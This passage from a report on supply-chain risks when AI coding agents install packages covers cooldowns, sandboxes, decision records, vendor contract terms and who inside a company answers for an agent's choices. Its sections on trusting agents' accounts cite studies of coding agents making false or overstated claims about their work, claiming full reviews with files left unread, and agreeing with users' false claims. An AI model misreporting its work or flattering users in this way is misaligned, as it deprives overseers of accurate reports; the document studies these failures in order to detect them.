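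Tools differ in how they exempt updates from a cooldown. Dependabot skips its cooldown for security updates and also turns off pnpm's and Yarn's cooldowns for them. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its cooldown automatically when the installed version has an advisory against it. npm's cooldown setting had no exemptions when it appeared in February 2026, but npm later added a list of exempt packages. A permanent exemption is risky because it also covers the next hijacked release of that package. Cargo's planned design avoids this risk by making the user request one exact version, which the lockfile then records.

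### Allowlists and sandboxes

An allowlist names the packages that an agent may install, and a company mirror can enforce it. It blocks all invented names and lookalikes, including those that an attacker has already registered, but keeping it up to date takes work. Approving one npm package means also approving its transitive dependencies, often dozens of them. A list that contains only names would have allowed every hijacked release in the Databricks study, so it must also specify versions or be combined with a cooldown.

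Some malicious packages will pass every check, but a sandbox limits what they can do. In a good setup, the agent installs packages in a temporary container that holds no credentials and can connect only to the mirror. The container then loses its network connection while the agent runs the tests. Only the changed project files leave the container, and the pipeline reinstalls the recorded package versions with its own checks. OWASP recommends most of these measures, along with temporary credentials for tasks that need credentials.

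Keeping credentials out of the container makes it easier to recover from an attack. After malicious releases appeared in more than 400 npm packages, Microsoft advised companies that had installed one with scripts enabled to treat the whole machine as possibly compromised, replace every exposed credential and rebuild whatever the machine had produced. A company that had installed the package in an empty container could have deleted the container and would have had few credentials, if any, to replace.

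Blocking install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, would probably have stopped many of the hijacked releases in the Databricks study from running code during installation, because 78% of the compromised versions had new or altered install scripts. A sandbox on the developer's machine protects only that machine. Malicious code that stays inactive during the tests will reach production and run there with real credentials.

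### Whether people read approval prompts

Bloom Security estimates 350 installs a month on a developer's machine, or about 16 per working day. At three minutes each, checking them properly would take 48 minutes a day. It seems unlikely that many people do this, and Anthropic has reported approval fatigue among its users.

OWASP says that many developers let their agents run with automatic approval. It also says that reviewers tend to miss edits to the lockfile because they concentrate on the change they asked for. It calls this the most common review failure with coding agents but gives no figures. Tanaka and colleagues cite some figures for update bots. In a 2017 study, people merged only about a third of the bots' pull requests, and in a 2023 study, automatic tools merged 8% of Dependabot's. When too many requests arrive, people evidently ignore most of them or let another program decide.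 An install prompt is harder to ignore because the agent stops until it gets an answer, so the easiest response is to approve.

The remedy is to use fewer approval prompts and put more information in each. If the first four checks run automatically, a person needs to decide only on unusual cases, such as a package that is new to the company, a request to skip the cooldown, or a package that wants to run an install script. The prompt should show the package's age, its publisher and why approval is needed, because even an attentive reader can't judge a package from its name. It should not include an option to approve all similar requests. A team can test whether its members read the prompts by occasionally having an agent request a harmless package that they ought to refuse.

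### What OWASP and OpenSSF recommend

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (2025), publishes text for developers to paste into an AI assistant's instructions. OWASP's advice is mostly for the people who run the agent, and much of it concerns controls outside the model. The difference matters most for invented packages. OpenSSF's text includes an instruction not to add dependencies that may be hallucinated, but a model that invents a package name usually can't detect that it has done so. OWASP recommends a hook or pipeline check that the model can't skip.

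The two also disagree about new releases. OpenSSF's text tells the model to "prefer the latest stable release", which was common advice in August 2025, when few package managers had a cooldown. OWASP advises developers to fix exact versions and update them through the normal process instead of following the model's suggestions. It also recommends blocking packages below a minimum age and treating any created less than 30 days ago as suspicious. These checks use the age of the package, not of the release. LiteLLM was years old when someone published its malicious versions, so a team that followed OWASP's wording literally would have let them in.

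OpenSSF's text includes an instruction for the model to avoid obscure dependencies when the standard library or a well-known package would do the job. No lookup can replace this instruction because it requires a judgement about the task, so it belongs in a prompt. A team could reasonably paste it in and use OWASP's external controls for everything else. The team should replace OpenSSF's line about the latest release with the rule that combines a cooldown and a vulnerability check, and have a hook or mirror enforce that rule.

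## Making an agent justify its choice and keep a record

Looking up a package cannot show whether a project needed it, and the agent's reasons for adding it are often lost when its session ends. Singla and colleagues point out that projects routinely archive bug reports and code changes but rarely record which alternatives someone considered before adding a dependency.

A decision record fills that gap. It should answer five questions:

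1. Why does the task need a package at all?
2. Why this package?
3. Why this version?
4. Which checks ran before the install, and what did they find?
5. Who approved it?

The agent has to explain why the task needs a package and why it picked that particular one. Tools can supply the version and the check results. The approval has to come from a person or from a rule a person wrote.

### What counts as a good choice

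Singla and colleagues' proposed benchmark, DepDec-Bench, offers criteria for judging the agent's answers. It sorts tasks into four families.

| Task family | Situation | Good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse-available | The project already has a suitable package | Use it |
| Justified-add | The project lacks the capability | Add a package that the policy allows |
| Avoid-unnecessary | A new package would work, but so would the standard library or existing code | Add nothing |
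| Policy-safe selection | The task requires a version change | Pick a version that is neither banned nor known to be vulnerable |

Each task can run both with and without the dependency policy in the prompt. When the agent doesn't see the policy, the benchmark scores the result against its own rules. An agent that does well only when it sees the policy can follow rules but doesn't make sound choices unaided. A company using such an agent would need to put its policy in every prompt and record which version the agent received.

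The benchmark has five measures. It rewards reuse of existing packages, penalises unnecessary additions, and checks choices against lists of allowed and banned packages. It also checks whether the chosen version had a known vulnerability and, if the choice was bad, how large an upgrade would fix it.

Two of the benchmark's scoring rules are worth copying into a decision record. An agent gets credit for reusing a package only if logs from a test run show that the code loaded it, so a mention in the agent's summary isn't enough. The benchmark also scores a version using only the advisories that were public on a fixed date. By that rule, an advisory published in June doesn't make a choice in May careless, but a company can defend its choice this way only if it recorded when it checked for advisories in May and what it found.

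DepDec-Bench was still a proposal in January 2026, so buyers can't yet use it to find out which agent chooses well. Singla and colleagues listed building the tasks and testing agents as next steps.

### The tdqm conversation

Asking an agent to justify its choice afterwards is natural but unreliable. Bagmar and Saraf reproduce a conversation in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to install tdqm, a misspelling of tqdm, and the agent installed it without any checks. When the user then asked, "But you installed it without verifying all this, right?", the agent agreed and listed what it should have done: look up the package on PyPI, review what it does, warn about the likely typo, and wait for confirmation.

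The package was harmless, and the agent said it exists to redirect people who mistype tqdm. The mistake is common. Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelled name in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub, though they treat such counts as rough estimates.

They conclude that the model knew how to check the package but didn't use that knowledge when it mattered. That seems right, although the evidence is only one conversation. The agent also said it had been uncertain about the name and had gone ahead anyway, but nothing in the published conversation shows that it was uncertain at the time. It may have made up this part of the explanation in response to the user's very leading question.

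An agent may give a misleading answer if the user's question is misleading. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user insists on something that a project's documentation contradicts. In six such exchanges, Codex went along with the false claim every time without mentioning the contradiction, and Claude Code never did. A manager who wants to know whether an agent checked something should look at the command log instead of asking, "You did check this, didn't you?"

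### How far to trust the agent's account

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes three records an agent leaves: its plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the log shows what it executed. Comparing the report with the log exposes many false claims about what the agent did.

Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37%). The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

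Many of the false claims were based on real evidence. One agent reported "All clean" because a code checker had printed that it checked 236 files, which showed only that the check had finished. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. An agent could make the same mistakes with a package by treating a finished vulnerability scan as a clean one, or by citing a scan of the old lockfile.

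An agent's claim to have read something deserves particular suspicion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on long but feasible review tasks. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rate is probably much lower for a quick advisory lookup. But if an agent records that it reviewed a package's source code, the log should show which files it opened.

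Other results are more favourable. In *Low-Cost Assays*, which ran each agent 12 times, most agents had no run in which they took a shortcut and reported the job as done. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests generally matched the code changes. These findings are compatible with the less favourable ones, because a description of an edit only has to match the edit, whereas the code doesn't show whether the agent ran a check.

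It is harder to find out whether an agent's stated reasons actually led to its choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate, later computation, which may simply build a plausible story from that answer. Reading more transcripts can't show whether it did. Smyth and colleagues also cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025), which found that written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer.

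Stated reasons still contain some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend among proprietary models, so a company shouldn't assume that a bigger commercial model will give more faithful explanations.

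A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by asking for reasons that don't depend on the agent's motives. For example, the reviewer can check the claim "Python's standard library can't verify this kind of signature" without knowing why the model thought of the package. A reason like "I chose the most reliable option" is hard to check and gives the reviewer little information.

The agent should also give its reasons before it installs a package. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. That is a problem for researchers studying the original decision, but it could help a company whose agent is about to install tdqm.

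### A record for one task

Suppose a company's service receives webhooks, which are automatic messages, from a payment provider. The provider signs each message with ECDSA P-256, a public-key signature scheme, and the agent must write code that rejects forgeries. Singla and colleagues use a similar task as an example of when adding third-party code is justified. A good solution calls an approved library such as Python's cryptography package, and a hand-written implementation fails.

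The harness opens the record when the agent asks to install the package, and the agent can write only in its own fields. The version number, times and results below are invented.

| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Harness, from the user's request | Verify ECDSA P-256 signatures on payment webhooks |
| Need | Agent | The standard library can't verify these signatures, and no package in the lockfile can |
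| Alternatives | Agent | Our own implementation: too easy to get wrong. The ecdsa package: not on the approved list |
| Package and source | Harness | cryptography 50.0.1, from the company mirror, with its checksum |
| Version rule | Harness | Newest release at least 7 days old with no known vulnerability |
| Checks | Harness | 3 December 2026, 10:14 UTC: source allowed, no advisory in OSV, released 19 days ago, provenance matches the expected repository |
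| Also installed | Harness, from the lockfile | cffi, pycparser |
| Evidence of use | Test runner | The tests loaded cryptography, accepted a valid signature and rejected an altered one |
| Not checked | Agent | Nobody read the package's source code |
| Approval | Person | Payments team lead, under the rule for new packages, with no exceptions |

This record should pass because the reviewer can confirm that the project needs the package by searching the lockfile and Python's documentation, and because every check has a result and a time. If the provider had signed its messages with a shared secret instead, Python's built-in hmac module would have been enough. A nearly identical record should then fail because the project wouldn't need the package.

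The "Not checked" field makes readers less likely to assume that a check the agent doesn't mention was done and found no problem. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* similarly requires contributors of AI-assisted bug fixes to state explicitly what they could not build, test or reproduce.

The approval is separate from the agent's proposal, as *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends recording who decided, on what authority, under which policy, for what reasons and with which exceptions. If the proposal and approval were in one block of text, an agent could write both its request and what looks like the approval.

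Evidence from tools can be wrong too. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) checked a configuration scanner's results with a second program, but both had interpreted the same Claude Code permission rule incorrectly. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. The full record should therefore name each tool and its version, so that someone can find the affected records if a tool turns out to have a bug.

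### A record that reads well and should fail

An agent given the same task could write this instead:

> The webhook handler needs industry-standard signature verification. I evaluated several options and chose cryptography, a widely used and actively maintained library. I pinned version 41.0.3, a mature release, for reproducibility and verified that it has no known vulnerabilities. All tests pass.

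The agent chose the right package, but version 41.0.3 has a published vulnerability, CVE-2023-49083. A busy reviewer might well approve the change anyway. Bagmar and Saraf used this version as one of their traps, and every agent they tested installed it.

The vulnerability can crash a program that loads certain certificate files, but this webhook handler wouldn't load them. A team with a good reason to use the old version could reasonably have accepted it. But according to the record, there is no vulnerability, so nobody had the chance to make that decision.

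The other claims are also weak. The record mentions "several options" without naming any, and no lookup supports the word "verified". "All tests pass" doesn't show whether any test tried a forged signature. The record also lacks an approval. A program could reject it in a second by looking up the version, but a person would first have to look past the confident wording. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that linked the quality of a pull request's description to its chances of acceptance.

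### Tying the record to the code

A record is of little use if someone can attach it to a different version of the package. It is safest to link the record to the package's entry in the lockfile. If anyone later changes the version, the entry will no longer match the record, and the build pipeline can require a new one.

The record should also identify the commit that added the package. If the record is part of that commit, it can't contain the commit's hash, because Git calculates the hash from the commit's contents. Developers also often combine or rewrite commits before merging them, which changes the hashes. The simplest solution is for the pipeline to create a short signed statement after the merge, listing the final commit hash and the checksums of the record and the whole lockfile.

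The pipeline or harness should sign the tool results with a key the agent can't reach. Otherwise the agent could sign fake results for a check that never ran. The person who approves the package should use a separate login, because an agent working in a developer's account may be able to use that developer's signing key.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the agent checked anything. The Linux kernel's rules forbid agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to add it and take full responsibility for the contribution. Companies should likewise require a person to approve each package and take responsibility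 for it, since they can't discipline an agent for a careless signature.

Some packages would never get a record under this system. Many agent setups start extra tools through the MCP standard, and their configuration may name a package without a version. Kapner and colleagues found such entries in 260 of the 1,063 MCP-using setups in their sample. The package can then change from one day to the next without any edit to the project's manifest. A company should pin these versions and require records for them as well.

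### How long to keep it

A company should keep the decision record for as long as anyone uses a version of the product that contained the package, and then until the deadline for legal claims has passed. The records are small, so storing them costs little. Some malicious packages stay undetected for years, so a record deleted after twelve months would be gone when investigators needed it.

Full session logs need their own retention period because they can contain passwords, customer data and private conversations. A year may be a reasonable default, provided the company stops deleting logs as soon as it suspects an incident. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes a hook that removes secrets from each session before saving it and linking it to the commit. Whatever the period, the record should contain the check results, not just a link to the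 log, since the log may be deleted before the record is.

### Formats that could carry the record

The simplest format is the commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message. *Lore* (2026) proposes trailers for constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, and what the commit's author did and didn't test. In the webhook example, one trailer would be "Rejected: ecdsa | not on the approved list". Standard Git commands can search these lines. But whoever writes the commit can put anything in them, so they are better for recording the agent's reasons than the check results.

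Trailers can also point to fuller evidence. In *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), GitHub says that each commit by its cloud agent names the person who assigned the task as co-author and links to the session log, which shows the tools Copilot used and its reasoning. The tool calls are stronger evidence than the reasoning, given the doubts about stated reasons.

*Tracybot* (2026) turns an agent session into an architectural decision record, a document format that many software teams use for design choices. It fills in the problem, the options and the outcome from the prompts and the agent's replies. It marks the record "accepted" once the code is committed. This could mislead a reviewer, because code can be committed without anyone approving the decision.

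An in-toto statement is the best fit for the signed part because a company can define the fields in its claim. Patchwork, a small open-source tool, creates a statement about the agent's session for each commit and stores it as a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing the commit's hash. The feature was off by default in version 0.6.9 because the format was still changing. An ordinary Git push doesn't upload notes, so a company using them needs to configure Git to push them or keep a second copy.

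Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* shows how a team that already produces SLSA provenance can copy trailers about AI use into a custom provenance field that other tools will ignore. The TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, has discussed accompanying the usual SBOM with an "AI bill of materials" that could record the model, its instructions, the amount of human review and who was responsible.

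Two other proposals concern AI authorship in general. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) specifies a file that records which lines a person or a model wrote, with links to the conversations. The file could show that an agent added a line to the manifest, but it has no standard field for the reason, and the specification excludes quality assessment. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026) proposes a signed format for messages, tool calls and reasoning that works across vendors. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Slides from an IETF meeting show how someone could remove an entry containing personal data and keep the rest of the record.

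Linux developers have moved towards recording less. The kernel's "Assisted-by" trailer used to name the agent and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, replaced both with "LLM", arguing that the names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, quoted in a reply by Stoakes (2026), wanted the line to describe what the AI had done, such as generating test cases.

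Reviewers probably don't need to see the model and harness versions. But a company investigating an incident may have to find every package that one faulty combination of model and harness chose, so the stored record should include both versions.

A company starting now could store the record as a file in the repository, sign an in-toto statement about it after the merge, and add one commit-message trailer that points to both. It wouldn't have to wait for any of the new proposals to become a standard.

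### Will agents fill the records with plausible text?

Agents will write filler if the form lets them. The failing webhook record is mostly filler, and more boxes for prose would only have produced more of it. To guard against this, the form should have few fields, and a program should compare the agent's answers with the evidence. If the agent claims that no existing package would do, the program can at least list the packages already in the lockfile next to that claim.

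Another model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the session's log. By the team's own labels, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's claim that `npm install` had created a lockfile because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, although the command normally creates one.

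Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against such a detector may learn to evade it. An agent could also avoid false claims by writing "not checked" everywhere. The harness can prevent that by running the required checks itself and blocking the installation if any result is missing.

The claim that the task needs a package is the hardest to test. If the package is new to the company, a second agent could attempt the task with new dependencies forbidden. If it succeeds with existing code, the first agent's justification was probably wrong, but a failure supports the justification only weakly, since the second agent may have missed a solution. This check roughly doubles the work, so it makes sense only for packages that the company would have to maintain for years.

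### Will anyone read them?

People mostly won't read these records, and the system shouldn't depend on them doing so. Even the Linux kernel's short trailer drew complaints, and Brauner wanted to keep a signal for careful reviewers while avoiding a "slew of metadata". A program should check every record and block the merge if a field is missing or the lockfile doesn't match. People should see only the records that need a decision.

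Reviewing a decision record for each added dependency is manageable. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents added about 70 dependencies for every 100 pull requests. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take about three and a half hours, and less in a company that has already approved many of the packages. Checking every install would take far more work, because agents install the same packages repeatedly, while a decision record is necessary only when the project's dependencies change.

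The other reader is someone who comes back months later with a question. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* gives the example of an engineer who asks on Friday why the team chose one way of retrying failed webhooks over another. The system finds the relevant parts of Monday's session and answers with links to the commits, and nobody has to read the log before then. A security team could similarly ask which products contain a package, who approved it and what the advisory database showed that day, as long as the record was made beforehand.

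## Dividing responsibility by contract and inside the organisation

Contracts largely determine who pays if approving a package was a mistake, even when a decision record shows who approved it. Most companies accept an agent vendor's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms leave the customer with nearly the whole cost. The company then has to decide which of its people are accountable for the agent's choices, and whether they have enough control to be held accountable.

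A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other.

### What the vendors accept

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, the customer must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using it. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account.

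OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a clause on agents: "You are responsible for actions they take". The clause covers "dots and related agentic features", dots being OpenAI's autonomous agents, and requires the customer to give clear instructions, set limits and review what the agents do. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the clause in a change dated 30 September. Codex is probably a related feature, but its own clause mentions only open-source licences, so a customer should ask OpenAI whether the agent clause covers it.

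GitHub is blunter in its terms for individual users, which took effect on 27 April 2026. It doesn't guarantee that output is free of vulnerabilities, and makes the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating it before use.

OpenAI's warranty and liability cap are in a separate business agreement. The May 2025 version promised that OpenAI's services would match their documentation. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas reports that it still limits what a customer can recover to twelve months of payments. A buyer should check whether the new version keeps the documentation warranty, because it is the most useful promise any of these vendors made. If the documentation says an agent has no network access by default and the agent fetches a package anyway, the customer can argue that OpenAI broke the warranty.

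| | Anthropic | OpenAI | GitHub, individual plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates output | Customer | Customer (May 2025 agreement) | User |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Customer, for all account activity | Customer, explicitly | User, for all account activity |
| Warranty of performance | None | Services match documentation (May 2025 agreement) | None |
| Most the vendor owes | 12 months' fees, and nothing for indirect losses | 12 months' fees, and nothing for indirect losses | No stated sum, but nothing for indirect losses, lost profits or lost data |
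| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |

Copilot Business and Enterprise customers have different terms. GitHub's *Customer Terms* page lists the Generative AI Services Terms for current direct purchases and an archived Copilot document for those made before 5 March 2026. Under the archived document, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the customer keeps "all responsibility" for its code, including any Copilot suggestions it uses.

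These contracts also differ on whether an agent's actions count as its output. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, defines output in its *Master Services Agreement* to include "actions". Anthropic defines it as responses to the customer's inputs. An install command fits Anthropic's definition, but what the package does once it runs may not. Even if it does not, the customer gains little, because it has already accepted responsibility for everything under its account.

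A company may need more than one contract for a single agent. If it runs Anthropic's model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the cloud platform. If a failure results from the combination of a model and a harness, each supplier could blame the other and rely on its own disclaimer.

### Indemnities cover copyright, not malware

The indemnities from Anthropic and OpenAI cover claims that the vendor's service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither covers malicious or vulnerable code. Even a wider indemnity would pay only for outsiders' claims, not for the company's own clean-up.

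Even the copyright protection may shrink when an agent installs packages. Anthropic won't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from combining output with technology that Anthropic didn't provide. OpenAI's exclusion is broader because it applies whenever output was "used in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Read literally, that could remove protection from almost any program that uses an outside package, even if the dispute concerned only code the model wrote. A court or arbitrator might read it more narrowly, but a customer would be safer getting the wording changed.

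Microsoft's promise to defend Copilot customers was also about copyright. In a 2024 version of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* terms, it applied only if the customer had set a filter to block suggestions that duplicated existing code. In July 2025, GitHub extended its indemnity to preview features for large customers and removed the indemnity's liability cap (*Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers*, 2025). The announcement doesn't specify which kinds of claim the indemnity covers, so a customer who wants help with a security claim should get that commitment in writing.

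Customers otherwise get very little protection when they use previews. Anthropic gives no indemnity for previews and limits its liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI also excludes them from its indemnities. GitHub (2026) limits its liability to $500 if the customer's agreement has no terms for previews. New agent features often start as previews. Claude Code's auto mode was one from March to July 2026, so a company that lost millions through it in those months might have been able to claim at most $1,000.

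The customer may even have to cover claims against the vendor. GitHub's individual users must do so when the claims arise from output they put into their products. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers had to cover, without a cap, claims related to their content or to applications they built on its services. If someone harmed by a bad package had sued OpenAI, the customer could therefore have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees. Anthropic requires less, mainly that customers cover claims about their inputs and prohibited uses.

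### Open-source licences

The maintainer's licence offers no better protection. The MIT licence, among the most common for npm packages, provides software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License puts "the entire risk" of the program's quality and performance on the user. The Apache License 2.0 makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the software is appropriate, although it allows for liability that the law may still impose, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts.

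These disclaimers seem fair for free software, since a volunteer who publishes a date library can't insure every bank that installs it. The case for similar wording in a paid product is weaker. Vendors can argue that a subscription costing a few hundred dollars can't include insurance against losses of millions, especially when the customer decides which credentials the agent can reach. That justifies some cap on liability, but not a refusal to promise that the product's own permission controls work.

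The Apache licence lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty for it, on their own responsibility. A company that needs a warranty for a particular package can therefore look for a commercial supplier that sells one.

### Where a $4.4 million loss lands

Suppose a company pays an agent vendor $1,000 a year for each of its 60 developers, or $60,000 in total. An agent installs a hijacked release of a popular package, which steals the company's cloud credentials and then its customers' data.

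The company spends $350,000 on investigation and rebuilding, owes $150,000 for cloud computing that the attacker used, and loses $900,000 in sales. Its customers lose $3 million, but the company's contracts with them cap its liability at $600,000. The total loss is $4.4 million, and the attacker is never found. The second column of figures is for a case where the company proves a breach by the vendor that the disclaimers don't excuse, but the cap still applies.

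| Who bears the loss | If every disclaimer holds | If the vendor owes damages up to its cap |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | $0 | $0 |
| Registry | $0 | $0 |
| Agent vendor | $0 | $60,000 |
| Company | $2,000,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Company's customers | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |

If the company wins its claim against the vendor, it recovers 3% of its loss, which might not cover its legal fees. The company's customers bear the largest share, although they didn't choose the agent or the package and probably never knew about either. The company is in a weak position to criticise the vendor's cap because it also capped its own liability to its customers.

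Because of the cap, the contract also gives the vendor very little reason to add safety checks, since it exposes the vendor to at most $60,000 of the $4.4 million loss in this example. The vendor's reputation gives it a further reason. Whether each disclaimer would hold depends on the law that applies, and some laws don't allow a company to exclude every kind of liability.

### Do the defaults fit the terms?

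Anthropic expects the customer to evaluate output before using it. But Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode, where only another of Anthropic's models evaluates an install command before it runs. Anthropic could answer that its terms leave the customer to decide where human review is appropriate, and that the customer can turn auto mode off. That answer is good if the company considered the setting and kept it, but poor if its developers updated the program without noticing the change.

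OpenAI's terms fit its defaults better. Codex's network approvals let the customer exercise the oversight that OpenAI requires, but the log that would help prove the customer did so is off by default.

Cursor, made by Anysphere, ties responsibility to a particular choice. According to ConductAtlas, users who switch on automatic execution accept sole responsibility for the consequences, including security vulnerabilities, and Anysphere undertakes to label the feature clearly. ConductAtlas gives the date printed on these terms as 3 September 2026. The warning at least comes when the user is making the decision. The trouble is that the user may be a junior developer who wants the prompts to stop, while the employer bears the loss. A company with its own agreement with Anysphere isn't bound by this clause, since Anysphere's *Terms of Service* give way to that agreement. (The website now heads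 the business agreement "Cursor is now Grok Build", so buyers may find it under either name.)

None of the harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested looked up published vulnerabilities before installing a package. A vendor can reasonably leave the customer to judge whether a project needs a package, because the customer knows the project. Putting the whole risk of a published vulnerability on the customer is much less reasonable when the harness could easily have checked for it.

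### What a customer can negotiate

Large customers can often change standard terms, and Anthropic's terms allow amendments signed by both parties. A vendor will probably refuse a general indemnity against malicious packages, because one hijacked release could affect thousands of its customers on the same day, but it is more likely to accept smaller requests.

The first should be a warranty that the harness's permission controls work as documented. OpenAI's 2025 promise about its documentation is a useful precedent. The customer should also ask for a higher cap on losses that those controls should have prevented. At five times the annual fees, the cap in the example would rise to $300,000, or 15% of the company's loss. A fixed cap of $1 million would cover half the loss and wouldn't depend on how many developers had subscriptions.

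The definition of loss matters as much as the size of the liability cap. Vendors exclude indirect losses, and the parties may later disagree about whether the cost of an investigation or of replacing a credential is indirect. The contract should list those costs as direct losses. It should also remove the cap for gross negligence, as OpenAI did in its May 2025 agreement. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such exception, although the law may impose one.

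Some requests would be easy for a vendor to meet. It could promise 30 days' notice before changing a default to let more commands run without approval. If it hosts the agent, it could also promise to warn the customer within a day of learning that a session installed a malicious package. Unlike PyPI, a vendor with session logs and billing addresses knows whom to warn. The customer should also ask that the copyright indemnity still apply when the agent combines its own code with open-source packages.

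A ten-person company will probably get none of this. It can still compare vendors' terms, keep preview features away from valuable credentials, and choose its own settings.

### Who answers inside the company

Vendors' terms make "the customer" responsible, which can leave no particular person in the company responsible. The following table shows one workable way to divide the responsibility in a company of about 300 people, including the 60 developers. Smaller companies can give several of these jobs to one person.

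| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents, models and subscriptions staff may use | Chief technology officer | Block other agents on company machines |
| The dependency policy, including sources and cooldown | Head of engineering | Change the package mirror's rules and delay a product release |
| Where automatic approval is allowed | Head of engineering, subject to the security lead's veto | Set it centrally so that developers can't override it |
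| A new package in a product | Lead of the team that maintains the product | Refuse the package and get time for an alternative |
| An urgent exception to the cooldown | Security engineer on call | Approve one exact version for one project |
| An agent outside engineering | Head of that department for the task, head of IT for the machine | Stop the task, and keep valuable credentials off the machine |
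| The response to a malicious package | Security lead | Take a product offline and replace credentials at any hour |
| Vendor contracts and insurance | Finance director | Refuse to renew a contract |

The head of engineering should own the dependency policy because that person answers for both late and insecure products. A security team that isn't accountable for delays may set a cooldown so long that developers soon find ways around it. An engineering manager with a deadline is tempted to set one that is too short, so the security lead needs a veto over automatic approval.

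The policy on automatic approval should depend more on where the agent runs than on how senior its user is. Individual developers shouldn't be able to enable it on a machine that holds production credentials, but they could reasonably leave it on all day in a container that has no credentials and can access only the company mirror.

Dependency changes need a reviewer from the team that will maintain the product. That reviewer is accountable for whether the project needed the package, but not for a malicious release that passed every automatic check. If the company wants someone to be accountable for the checks, it should name the person who can change them.

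Agents used outside engineering are harder to supervise because their users may not know that they are installing software. An accountant might ask an agent to combine some spreadsheets, and the agent might fetch a Python package to do it. The accountant can't be expected to review that package, so the department head should answer for the task and the IT department for what the agent can install. IT can have these agents use the same package mirror as the developers, usually with a much shorter list of allowed packages.

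Personal subscriptions make this worse. Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, make the individual responsible for the agent's actions. If the accountant was using a personal plan when the company's machine was infected, the company has no contract with the vendor covering that use and may have no access to the logs. Supplying business accounts is likely to work better than a ban, because people who find an agent useful will often keep using it without telling the company.

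Companies should also deliberately choose who owns the accounts their agents use. GitHub allows "machine accounts" for automated work, but a person has to accept the terms for each one. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". In many companies the owner will be whichever developer created the account. The company should transfer it to someone who controls the agent's permissions, and transfer it again when that person leaves.

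### When the named owner has no control

Naming someone in a table of responsibilities achieves little if that person can't change what they are responsible for. A company can test this by asking the head of engineering to turn off automatic approval on every company machine by the end of the day. If the head of engineering has to email 60 developers and ask them to change their own settings, they don't control the setting they are responsible for.

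Other signs take longer to notice. The owner may not be able to list the agents in use, or may learn from a developer that a vendor changed a default two months ago. Teams may skip the cooldown without asking. A reviewer who gets 16 requests a day and has never refused one is probably approving them unread, and a reviewer who can't delay a release has little reason to read them. Shared logins are also a bad sign, because nobody can show who approved what.

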